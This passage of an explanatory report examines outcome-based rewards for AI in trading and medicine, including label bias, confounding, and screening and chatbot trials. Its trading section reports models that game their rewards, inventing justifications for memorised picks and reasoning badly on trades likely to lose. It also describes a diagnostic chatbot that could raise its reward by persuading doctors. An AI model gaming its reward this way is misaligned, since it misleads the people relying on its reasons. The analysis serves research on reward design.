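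### Profit with and without a check on the reasoning

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns when profit is its only reward. Each day, their model, Qwen3-8B, received a long summary of news and market data along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It picked shares and explained its choice. The reward r was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares and minus 0.3% for trading costs. They trained the model on the Chinese market from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025.

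With profit as the only reward, the return on Chinese shares rose from 32.6% to 37.6%, but a score for how well the model's explanations matched the evidence dropped from 0.90 to 0.44. The rate of invented claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues believe that the model had memorized which shares did well during training and made up reasons for buying them. Like the Brier score, this reward did not depend on the written reasoning.

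Their remedy is a rubric reward. A program finds the passages about the chosen shares in the day's news, and another language model, the judge, makes three comparisons:

1. whether the evidence supports the reasoning;
2. whether the decision follows from the reasoning;
3. whether the evidence supports the decision.

The average of the three is a grounding score, s, between 0 and 1. Selecting the passages first matters because the full input is about 30,000 tokens, or word fragments. When the judge read all of it, the trained model returned 26.5% instead of 37.8%, and its grounding was 0.81 instead of 0.97.

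Sun and colleagues compared three ways of combining s with the profit:

- **Additive:** r + 2s
- **Simple multiplication:** r × s
- **Asymmetric:** r × (0.5 + s) for a gain and r × (2 − s) for a loss

The table shows the rewards for a gain or loss of four percentage points.

| Trade | Additive | Simple multiplication | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, well grounded (s = 0.9) | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
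| Gain, poorly grounded (s = 0.2) | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss, well grounded | −2.2 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Loss, poorly grounded | −3.6 | −0.8 | −7.2 |

Simply multiplying the return by the reasoning score shrinks the penalty for a loss when the reasoning is bad. The model can't predict which trades will lose, but it can learn to reason badly in situations where its picks have tended to lose. After training with this formula, grounding averaged 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. Part of that gap may arise because badly reasoned trades lose more often, but with the asymmetric formula, grounding on losing trades was 0.97.

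The main results are averages over five training runs for each version of the model.

| Model | China: return | China: Sharpe ratio | China: grounding | US: return | US: Sharpe ratio | US: grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.66 |
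| Additive | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Asymmetric | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.78 |

The best-supported result is that, in the Chinese market, models trained on either reward combining profit with the reasoning check earned at least as much as models trained on profit alone. The high grounding scores there are less impressive because training had rewarded the same score.

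Sun and colleagues also conclude that the asymmetric reward generalizes better to a new market. But on US shares, every trained version earned less on average than the untrained model. The asymmetric version beat the profit-only version by 2.7 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors based on the spread between training runs. That spread leaves out most of the chance variation, because all five runs traded in the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. The market index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained model in both countries, but four months is too short to establish that difference either.

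The asymmetric formula also has the side effect of encouraging risk. When grounding is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged. A well-argued bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 10% then has an expected reward of +2.5, although its expected profit is zero. The trained model's largest fall from a peak in the Chinese test was 12.0%, against 9.8% for the untrained model. The additive version's largest fall was almost the same as the trained model's, so the asymmetric formula can't be the only cause.

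A profitable trade can be lucky even when its explanation is sound. Share prices usually reflect public news within minutes or hours, so a model can summarize the news faithfully, draw a sensible conclusion and still have no advantage over the market. Sun and colleagues argue that their check filters out luck because a lucky trade will have a weak explanation, but that is true of only some trades.

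### Strategies that look skilled until a rare loss

The Sharpe calculation assumes that past returns show how much the returns can vary, which isn't true of some strategies. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, gave the well-known example of Capital Decimation Partners, an imaginary fund that regularly sells put options on the S&P 500 index of US shares. A put option works like insurance, because it pays the buyer if the index falls below a set level, here about 7% under the current one. With actual prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund would have lost money in only 6 of 96 months, and its Sharpe ratio would have been 1.94, about twice that of the index. Running the fund would have taken no skill, and a severe crash could have wiped it out.

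A smaller invented case shows the problem in numbers. Each month, a strategy earns about 1% more than a safe investment with a probability of 98% and loses 60% with a probability of 2%. Its average monthly return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%

The chance of getting through two years without the large loss is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. If the ordinary months vary with a standard deviation of 1%, such a record has a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5. By the formula above, four months would be enough to prove skill, even though the true ratio is about −0.1.

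Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007), showed that managers can also raise their expected Sharpe ratio by changing their risk along the way. A manager who has had a lucky start takes less risk to protect the average, and one who has started badly takes more. They proposed a measure that managers without real information can't expect to improve with such tricks. With monthly returns x above the safe rate and a typical setting for investors' dislike of risk, it is

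Θ = −6 × ln(average of 1/(1 + x)²)

The measure penalizes large losses heavily. The invented strategy scores about −49% a year over the full range of outcomes, but it still scores about +12% in a two-year record without the loss. Like a proper scoring rule, the measure is right on average over many records, but the score from any one record leaves out losses that haven't happened yet.

Standard GRPO, which both Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 use, makes this worse. Suppose half the answers in a group choose the invented strategy and half choose cash. Without the division by the standard deviation, the strategy's expected weight is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 30 = −0.11, and training correctly moves the model toward cash. With the division, the strategy gets a weight of +1 in an ordinary month and −1 in a disastrous one. Its expected weight is then +0.96, so the model learns to choose a strategy that loses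 money on average. The cap in the Trading-R0 reward has a similar effect, because a cap at 5% penalizes a 60% loss no more than a 5% loss. Neither study let its model sell options, but some shares behave similarly, such as those of an indebted company that pays high dividends until it collapses.

Large losses do dominate some real trading records. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed several hundred language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency futures and similar contracts, mostly with simulated money at live prices. These contracts let traders bet with borrowed money, and the exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, a position when losses have nearly used up the deposit. Liquidations ended 3.2% of 6,400 positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. If liquidations occurred at random, an agent would have a 38%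 chance of completing 30 trades without one.

A developer can penalize dangerous behavior directly, but only the kinds they have thought of. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) describes a currency-trading reward that gives profit a weight of 1, the penalty for a forced liquidation a weight of 2, and the penalty for adding to a losing position a weight of 0.12. A trader who doubles the bet after every loss will usually win back the money, but ten losses in a row cost 1,023 times the first bet.

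Fixed limits are another option. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 0.39% per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoiding liquidations. The agents would still have lost money overall.

### Tests in live markets

Simulations with old prices can also overstate a model's profits by assuming that it could always buy at the recorded price, or by ignoring trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of language-model traders and found that only 47 reported trading costs and only 50 reported using a test period that came after the training period. Training in a live market would avoid these problems, but *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) points out that every experimental trade would then spend real money, which makes large-scale training impractical.

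Several groups have at least tested models on live markets. The company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in its Alpha Arena contest, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models make simulated trades at live prices. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models real money to use on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Barton and colleagues also ran an earlier contest in which about 3,500 users funded their own agents.

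| Test | Market | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena (ForkLog) | Cryptocurrency, real money | Just over two weeks | Two models gained and four lost; results from +22% to −59% |
| Yu and colleagues | US shares, simulated trades | 50 trading days | All 21 gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Polymarket, simulated trades | 50 trading days | 17 of 21 lost; results from +21% to −58% |
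| Zhang and colleagues | Kalshi, real money | 57 days | All six lost, by 16% to 31% |
| Barton and colleagues | New cryptocurrencies, real money | 21 days | 16% of accounts made a profit |

The rankings within these tests mean little. In the Kalshi test, one model was up 15.5% after less than four weeks and finished down 20%. The best Sharpe ratio on US shares, 2.64 for GPT-4.1, was only about 1.2 standard errors above zero after 50 trading days, and the S&P 500 rose by about 5% in that time. GPT-4.1 lost 34% on Polymarket over the same weeks. Across all 21 models, success in one market was almost uncorrelated with success in the other. Yu and colleagues infer that each market needs its own strategy, but luck would produce the same pattern. To measure luck, Barton and colleagues gave agents identical instructions, and the results still differed by about $3,500.

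The widespread losses are harder to attribute to chance. Barton and colleagues' later group of agents profited on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a group of human traders on the same exchange. The agents would have lost money even without fees. Costs and the choice of market also matter, since the Kalshi models lost only 1.1% on average in a parallel test on Polymarket, where they could pick their own markets and traded less.

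Most of the models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It isn't clear how much a stronger model helps. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 did no measurably better than Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost about a twenty-fifth as much to run. The live tests also used general-purpose models, and none compared a model trained on profit with the same model before that training. It is therefore still unknown whether profit is a good reward in a live market.

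### What an analyst's rating could add

An analyst can recognize a danger before it shows up in the returns. One who reads that a fund is selling put options knows on the first day that a crash could ruin it, but a reward based on profit can't reflect that risk until a crash comes.

A careful explanation is weak evidence that a trade is safe, so the analyst has to examine the position itself. Barton and colleagues' agents sometimes worked out in writing how far the price would have to move before the exchange liquidated (forcibly closed) their position, then took positions of the same size anyway. The exchange liquidated the position in 5.8% of cases where agents wrote down this calculation and 1.2% of cases where they did not, probably because agents wrote it when planning an aggressive trade. A rater who valued attention to risk might have rated the more dangerous trades higher.

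Analysts' opinions on whether a share will rise contain some information. Womack's *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?* (1996) found that shares with a new "buy" recommendation gained about 2.4% relative to similar shares, mostly within a month, while those with a new "sell" recommendation lost about 9.1% over six months. *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001), by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, found that buying the best-rated US shares and betting against the worst-rated ones earned more than 4% a year before trading costs if the investor reacted to new ratings daily. After those costs, the profit was not reliably above zero.

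The relationship between ratings and returns can also reverse. In a follow-up, *Reassessing the Returns to Analysts' Stock Recommendations* (2003), Barber and colleagues found that in 2000, when the boom in technology shares ended, the shares analysts favored least beat the market by about 49% and those they favored most trailed it by about 31%. A reward model trained on ratings from the late 1990s would have learned the analysts' preferences just before the shares they favored fell far behind the market.

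Brokers' analysts published these ratings and had business reasons to be kind to companies. An analyst paid to rate a model's trades in private would have less reason to flatter anyone but would find prices just as hard to predict. A developer will probably learn more by asking the analyst what could make a position lose half its value. Someone else can check the answer against the terms of the trade without waiting for the loss.

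## Which outcomes does medicine observe, and what do they measure?

An illness usually enters a patient's medical record because a doctor decided to look for it, whereas a share has a price whether or not a fund buys it. Doctors also treat what they find, which changes what happens next. The outcomes in medical records therefore depend partly on the same judgments that a developer may hope to improve on. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on models that support human decisions, distinguishes between missing outcomes, outcomes that an intervention has altered, and recorded outcomes that differ from what people care about. Collecting more of the same records doesn't solve any of these problems.

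### Who gets tested

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients in an emergency department have a certain disease. Doctors test 200 of the patients and find 60 cases.

| Group | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Untested | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The records contain a result only for the first row. A model trained on the tested patients alone will predict the disease three times as often as it occurs. If the developer counts the untested patients as healthy, the recorded rate drops to 6%, and 40 ill patients get the wrong label. These errors are systematic because they fall on patients whose illness doctors tend to miss. The model learns to miss it too, but will still do well in a test that uses the same labels. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for records that hold outcomes only for cases on which an earlier decision-maker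 acted.

Sometimes the developer can use the records to correct for which patients were tested. Suppose the doctors tested all 100 patients who had chest pain and found 55 ill, then tested 100 of the other 900, chosen at random, and found 5 ill. The random sample represents all 900, so the developer can estimate that 5% of them, or 45, were ill. Adding the 55 with chest pain gives 100, which is the correct total.

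The repair fails if the doctors picked the second group because those patients looked pale, and nobody recorded that. The 5% is then too high for the rest of the 900, and the records don't show by how much. Without further assumptions, the 800 untested patients could all be healthy or all be ill, so the true rate could be anything from 6% to 86%. Current theory can't remove this uncertainty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers if tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk, and if every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. It derives only ranges when decision-makers saw information that isn't in the data, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

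### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Doctors differ in how readily they order tests. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this variation, since one doctor might have tested a patient whom another left untested. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 randomly assigned patients. The first tests 100 and finds 45 cases, and the second tests 200 and finds 60. If the second doctor tests everyone the first would have tested, the extra 100 tests found 15 cases. The borderline patients, whom only the second doctor would test, therefore have a risk of about 15%, half the average among all those the second doctor tested. The risk among the 800 patients whom neither doctor would test remains unknown.

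Economists and computer scientists used similar differences to study bail. Courts learn whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases them. But courts assign many cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, then compare crimes among the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all known, with crimes among the 80 whom strict judges released. This method can test jailing more defendants but not releasing more, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done.

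In simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers also considered whether the comparison was unfair because judges were pursuing some other aim, such as preventing violent crime in particular. This is unlikely, because all categories of crime fell, including violent crime.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. For untested patients, they looked at what happened afterwards. Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and who gained nothing from the test. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems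 or die. Testing rates varied between hospital shifts, and a comparison of shifts supported both findings.

Later health events fill in many of the missing labels, but they don't measure quite the same thing as a test. An untested patient who has a mild heart attack and recovers at home counts as healthy. The study is still strong evidence against using doctors' decisions as the training signal, because the doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and a reward model trained on their judgments would learn to do the same.

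### When treatment changes the outcome

A model can learn a misleading rule even from a complete set of outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. They did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well.

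Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. The model predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients and recommends sending them home, where their risk is 20%. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals won't reveal the mistake, because the asthma patients among them also received intensive care.

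The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 at separating patients who died from those who survived, where 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77, but the researchers still chose it. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by removing asthma patients from the data, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked low-risk because they received more care.

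Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to train a more accurate model that people can read and edit. It learned the asthma rule again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Patients also had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea, a sign of kidney trouble. This pattern came from testing rather than treatment, since doctors typically skip that test when a patient looks well. The missing value therefore reflects a doctor's judgment, and a model that replaced the doctor would lose that information.

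Caruana (2022) points out in a later talk that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care. But a hospital deciding who should get that care needs to know how patients would fare without it, and the records of treated patients don't contain that outcome. Randomizing treatment would supply it, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical. A developer who trains on outcomes therefore needs a doctor to check the patterns, and in this case a doctor could spot the error at a glance.

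### Pain and cost as labels

A developer also has to choose which outcome to use. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss something in the knee.

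A team of computer scientists and health researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee from the X-ray alone. The training set had 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, and the test set came from another 1,295 people. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Radiologists' standard grades accounted for 9% of this gap, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the radiologists' grades left out.

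The researchers checked whether the network had simply learned to recognize a patient's race. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which suggests it had not. A network trained without any Black patients still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, and networks trained on equally large, racially mixed sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. Both the new label and the more varied patients seem to have helped.

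The pain score is an outcome rather than a preference rating, even though patients supply it, because they are describing their knees, not judging the network's output. The score is noisy, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers calculated that using the network's predictions instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They could not test whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

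*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, a label that seemed more objective than reported pain but was more misleading. Costs are exact and available for everyone who has received care, but they depend on access as well as illness. If two patients each need $10,000 of care, and one gets 90% of it and the other 60%, the second patient's costs will be a third lower, so that patient will look healthier.

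The risk score was a prediction of cost. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better predictions of cost would not have solved the problem, because even perfect predictions would have reflected the difference in access.

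In both studies, the researchers discovered the problem by comparing the usual measure with another sign of illness, the grades with reported pain and the costs with medical signs of uncontrolled disease. A developer can make the same comparison before training, and should be especially suspicious of a label that depends on how much care a patient managed to get.

### Learning treatment from survival

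A policy that chooses treatments faces all these problems at every step. The best-known attempt to train one concerned sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on old hospital records. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and grouped the possible treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not. The algorithm then worked backward to estimate which doses led to survival for patients in each condition.

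In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy recommended. Those doses may have been good. But doctors may also depart from a standard course more often when a patient is in trouble, in which case the patients who received the recommended doses would have done better anyway.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) raises this concern about unrecorded reasons for treatment. Several of the sepsis policy's developers were among its authors. They also warn that a large database may contain very few patients whose treatment resembles the new policy. For example, if doctors choose the recommended combination 80% of the time at each step, they will follow it through three days, or 18 steps, for

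0.8¹⁸ ≈ 1.8%

of patients. If they choose it half the time, the share is about one in 260,000. An estimate of the policy's value then depends on a handful of people and their luck. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at the policy's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

In the more recent *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a narrower decision, when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had about 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital. Because the policy only decides when to start one drug, many more patients match it than would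 match a broader one. But the result still compares patients whose doctors made different choices, possibly for reasons missing from the records. A trial that randomized the timing would remove that doubt.

### Cancers found now and cancers found later

Randomized trials avoid comparing patients who were different to begin with, but researchers still have to decide what to measure and for how long. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists.

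An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
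| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

A trial can count detected cancers soon after screening, but that count includes cancers whose detection didn't help the woman. The number of interval cancers, the ones that screening missed, is closer to what matters. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would also have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only about 0.2. The rest were probably a mix of cancers that the next screening would have caught and cancers that would never have caused harm. Detecting the harmless ones is called overdiagnosis.

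The small drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The result still met the trial's main aim of showing that the AI group did no more than 20% worse. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%, compared with about 46,000 to confirm the difference in detection.

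The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Sensitivity is the number of detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening detects more, including cancers that would never have mattered. If the AI group had had the same interval rate as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78%

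About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from detection alone.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a more favorable view. The panel argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which supports the same conclusion. These are good signs, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

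Results also depend on the existing care that the AI supplements or replaces. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection hardly changed. In a study in Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average effect across these two studies and the Swedish trial but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

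Colonoscopy trials have the same gap between early and late measures. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share found to have at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

### Better-rated care in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has compared physicians' ratings with what happened to patients. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The patient never sees the tool, and the clinician decides what to do about each warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. According to physicians' ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13%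 fewer treatment errors than those without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports the results of a randomized trial that followed. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Experts decided which cases counted as treatment failures, so this outcome still required human judgment, but they judged what had happened to the patient rather than how good the care looked.

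The ratings again favored the tool. The medical reference service epocrates reports that clinicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to found the AI group's notes more complete and its diagnoses and treatment plans better. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

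The trial can't settle whether the raters were wrong, because treatment failure was so rare. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the plausible range runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 more, and allowing for patients who shared a clinician would widen it. If the tool prevented 16% of failures, in line with the drop in diagnostic errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need some 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

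Fourteen days is also too short to capture some of the most important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician said she would have missed an infant's heart murmur without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started medication, and the child may need surgery. If the clinician had missed the murmur, the defect might have gone unnoticed for months, so a 14-day measure could have counted the visit as a success whether or not she caught it.

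On the other hand, the raters may have overestimated the improvement. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and raters who judge care from those notes may score it higher even if the treatment was the same. Also, most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so many of the errors physicians identify make no difference to the patient. Until a larger or longer trial separates these explanations, the ratings are good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians wrote and planned, but weak evidence that it made patients healthier.

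### How diagnostic language models get their grades

Language models that answer medical questions mostly learn from immediately available signals, such as exam answer keys and the diagnoses in published cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which a model must ask for information and order examinations before naming a disease. The published diagnosis is a realized outcome, but the selection is extreme because a journal prints unusual cases that somebody eventually solved. A model trained on them could learn to suspect rare diseases far too often.

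Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's work, because someone has already decided which findings to include. In a randomized trial Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on such cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A model's high score on written cases therefore doesn't show that doctors who use the model will make better diagnoses.

Most questions that people ask a health chatbot have no single right answer, and for these developers use physicians' written criteria. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each one and assigned every criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

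points earned / total of all positive points

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The criteria give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting a wrong dose of a drug. An answer that recommends an ambulance but suggests a wrong dose and doesn't ask about other symptoms scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. Developers can also use this kind of score as a rubric reward during training, but the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a weak grader then makes more and more mistakes in the model's favor.

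A rubric is still a foresight rating, since the physicians wrote the criteria without knowing what happened to any user. But some criteria are based on many past outcomes. A physician who gives points for recommending aspirin after a suspected heart attack relies on evidence such as the ISIS-2 trial of 1988, which randomized about 17,000 patients and found that aspirin reduced deaths. A criterion like this is probably a better training signal than the outcome of any one conversation. Where no such trial exists, the criterion is a physician's estimate, and physicians' estimates of risk are often far off.

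Studies with real patients have begun, but their outcomes are not always independent of the model. In October 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced a test of Google's medical chatbot AMIE in a primary care clinic. The chatbot interviewed 98 patients in Boston up to five days before their appointments. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although up to six conversations needed a physician's correction or addition. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare these patients with a control group.

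Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. But the doctors received the transcript before the appointment, so a suggestion could influence which tests they ordered and which diagnosis they made. If a developer used agreement with that diagnosis as a reward, the chatbot could increase its reward by persuading the doctor. To prevent this, a second doctor who had not seen the transcript could have examined each patient and decided on the tests.

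## How can a measured outcome improve while the real one does not?

A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. A seller can win customers with false claims, and an influential forecaster can help cause the event it predicted. Someone can also alter the record used to determine the result. In each case, the measured outcome improves without any gain in skill. Measuring for longer may never reveal the problem, though it can reveal that a trading profit hid the risk of a rare loss.

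### Turning away the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar figures that November. These "report cards" adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse for it.

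The adjustment can account only for what the records show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon sees 100 patients whose records look alike. For 80 of them, the risk of dying after a bypass is 2%. The surgeon can tell by examining the other 20 that they are frailer. Their risk of dying is 15% with the operation and 25% without it.

| | Surgeon operates on all 100 | Surgeon operates on the healthier 80 |
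|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Published death rate | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths among frail patients without surgery | 0 | 5.0 |
| All expected deaths | 4.6 | 6.6 |

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in records from 1987 to 1994 of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. They compared the change in patients' results in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states, first for about 968,000 bypass patients and then for about 1.77 million patients hospitalized with a heart attack. Surgeons can usually choose who gets a bypass but not who has a heart attack, so harm to the patients they turn away should appear in the second group.

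| Estimated effect of the report cards | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the year before treatment, a sign of earlier illness | down 4–5% | up 2–3% |
| Deaths within a year | down 1.0–1.2 percentage points | up about 0.5 points, which could be chance |

The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to affect decisions. Among sicker heart attack patients, those who had been in the hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points. These patients also received fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. The additional bypasses went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Someone who looked only at bypass patients would have concluded that the report cards saved lives.

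Earlier studies of New York had credited the report cards with large improvements in surgery. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths among bypass patients but attributed it to surgeons' choice of patients. A survey they cite supports this explanation, with 63% of surgeons saying the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Both explanations may be partly right. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) describes later work by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better quality when states made the results public.

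Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit, as more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. They warn that their data cover at most the first four years, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills. As a remedy, they suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation.

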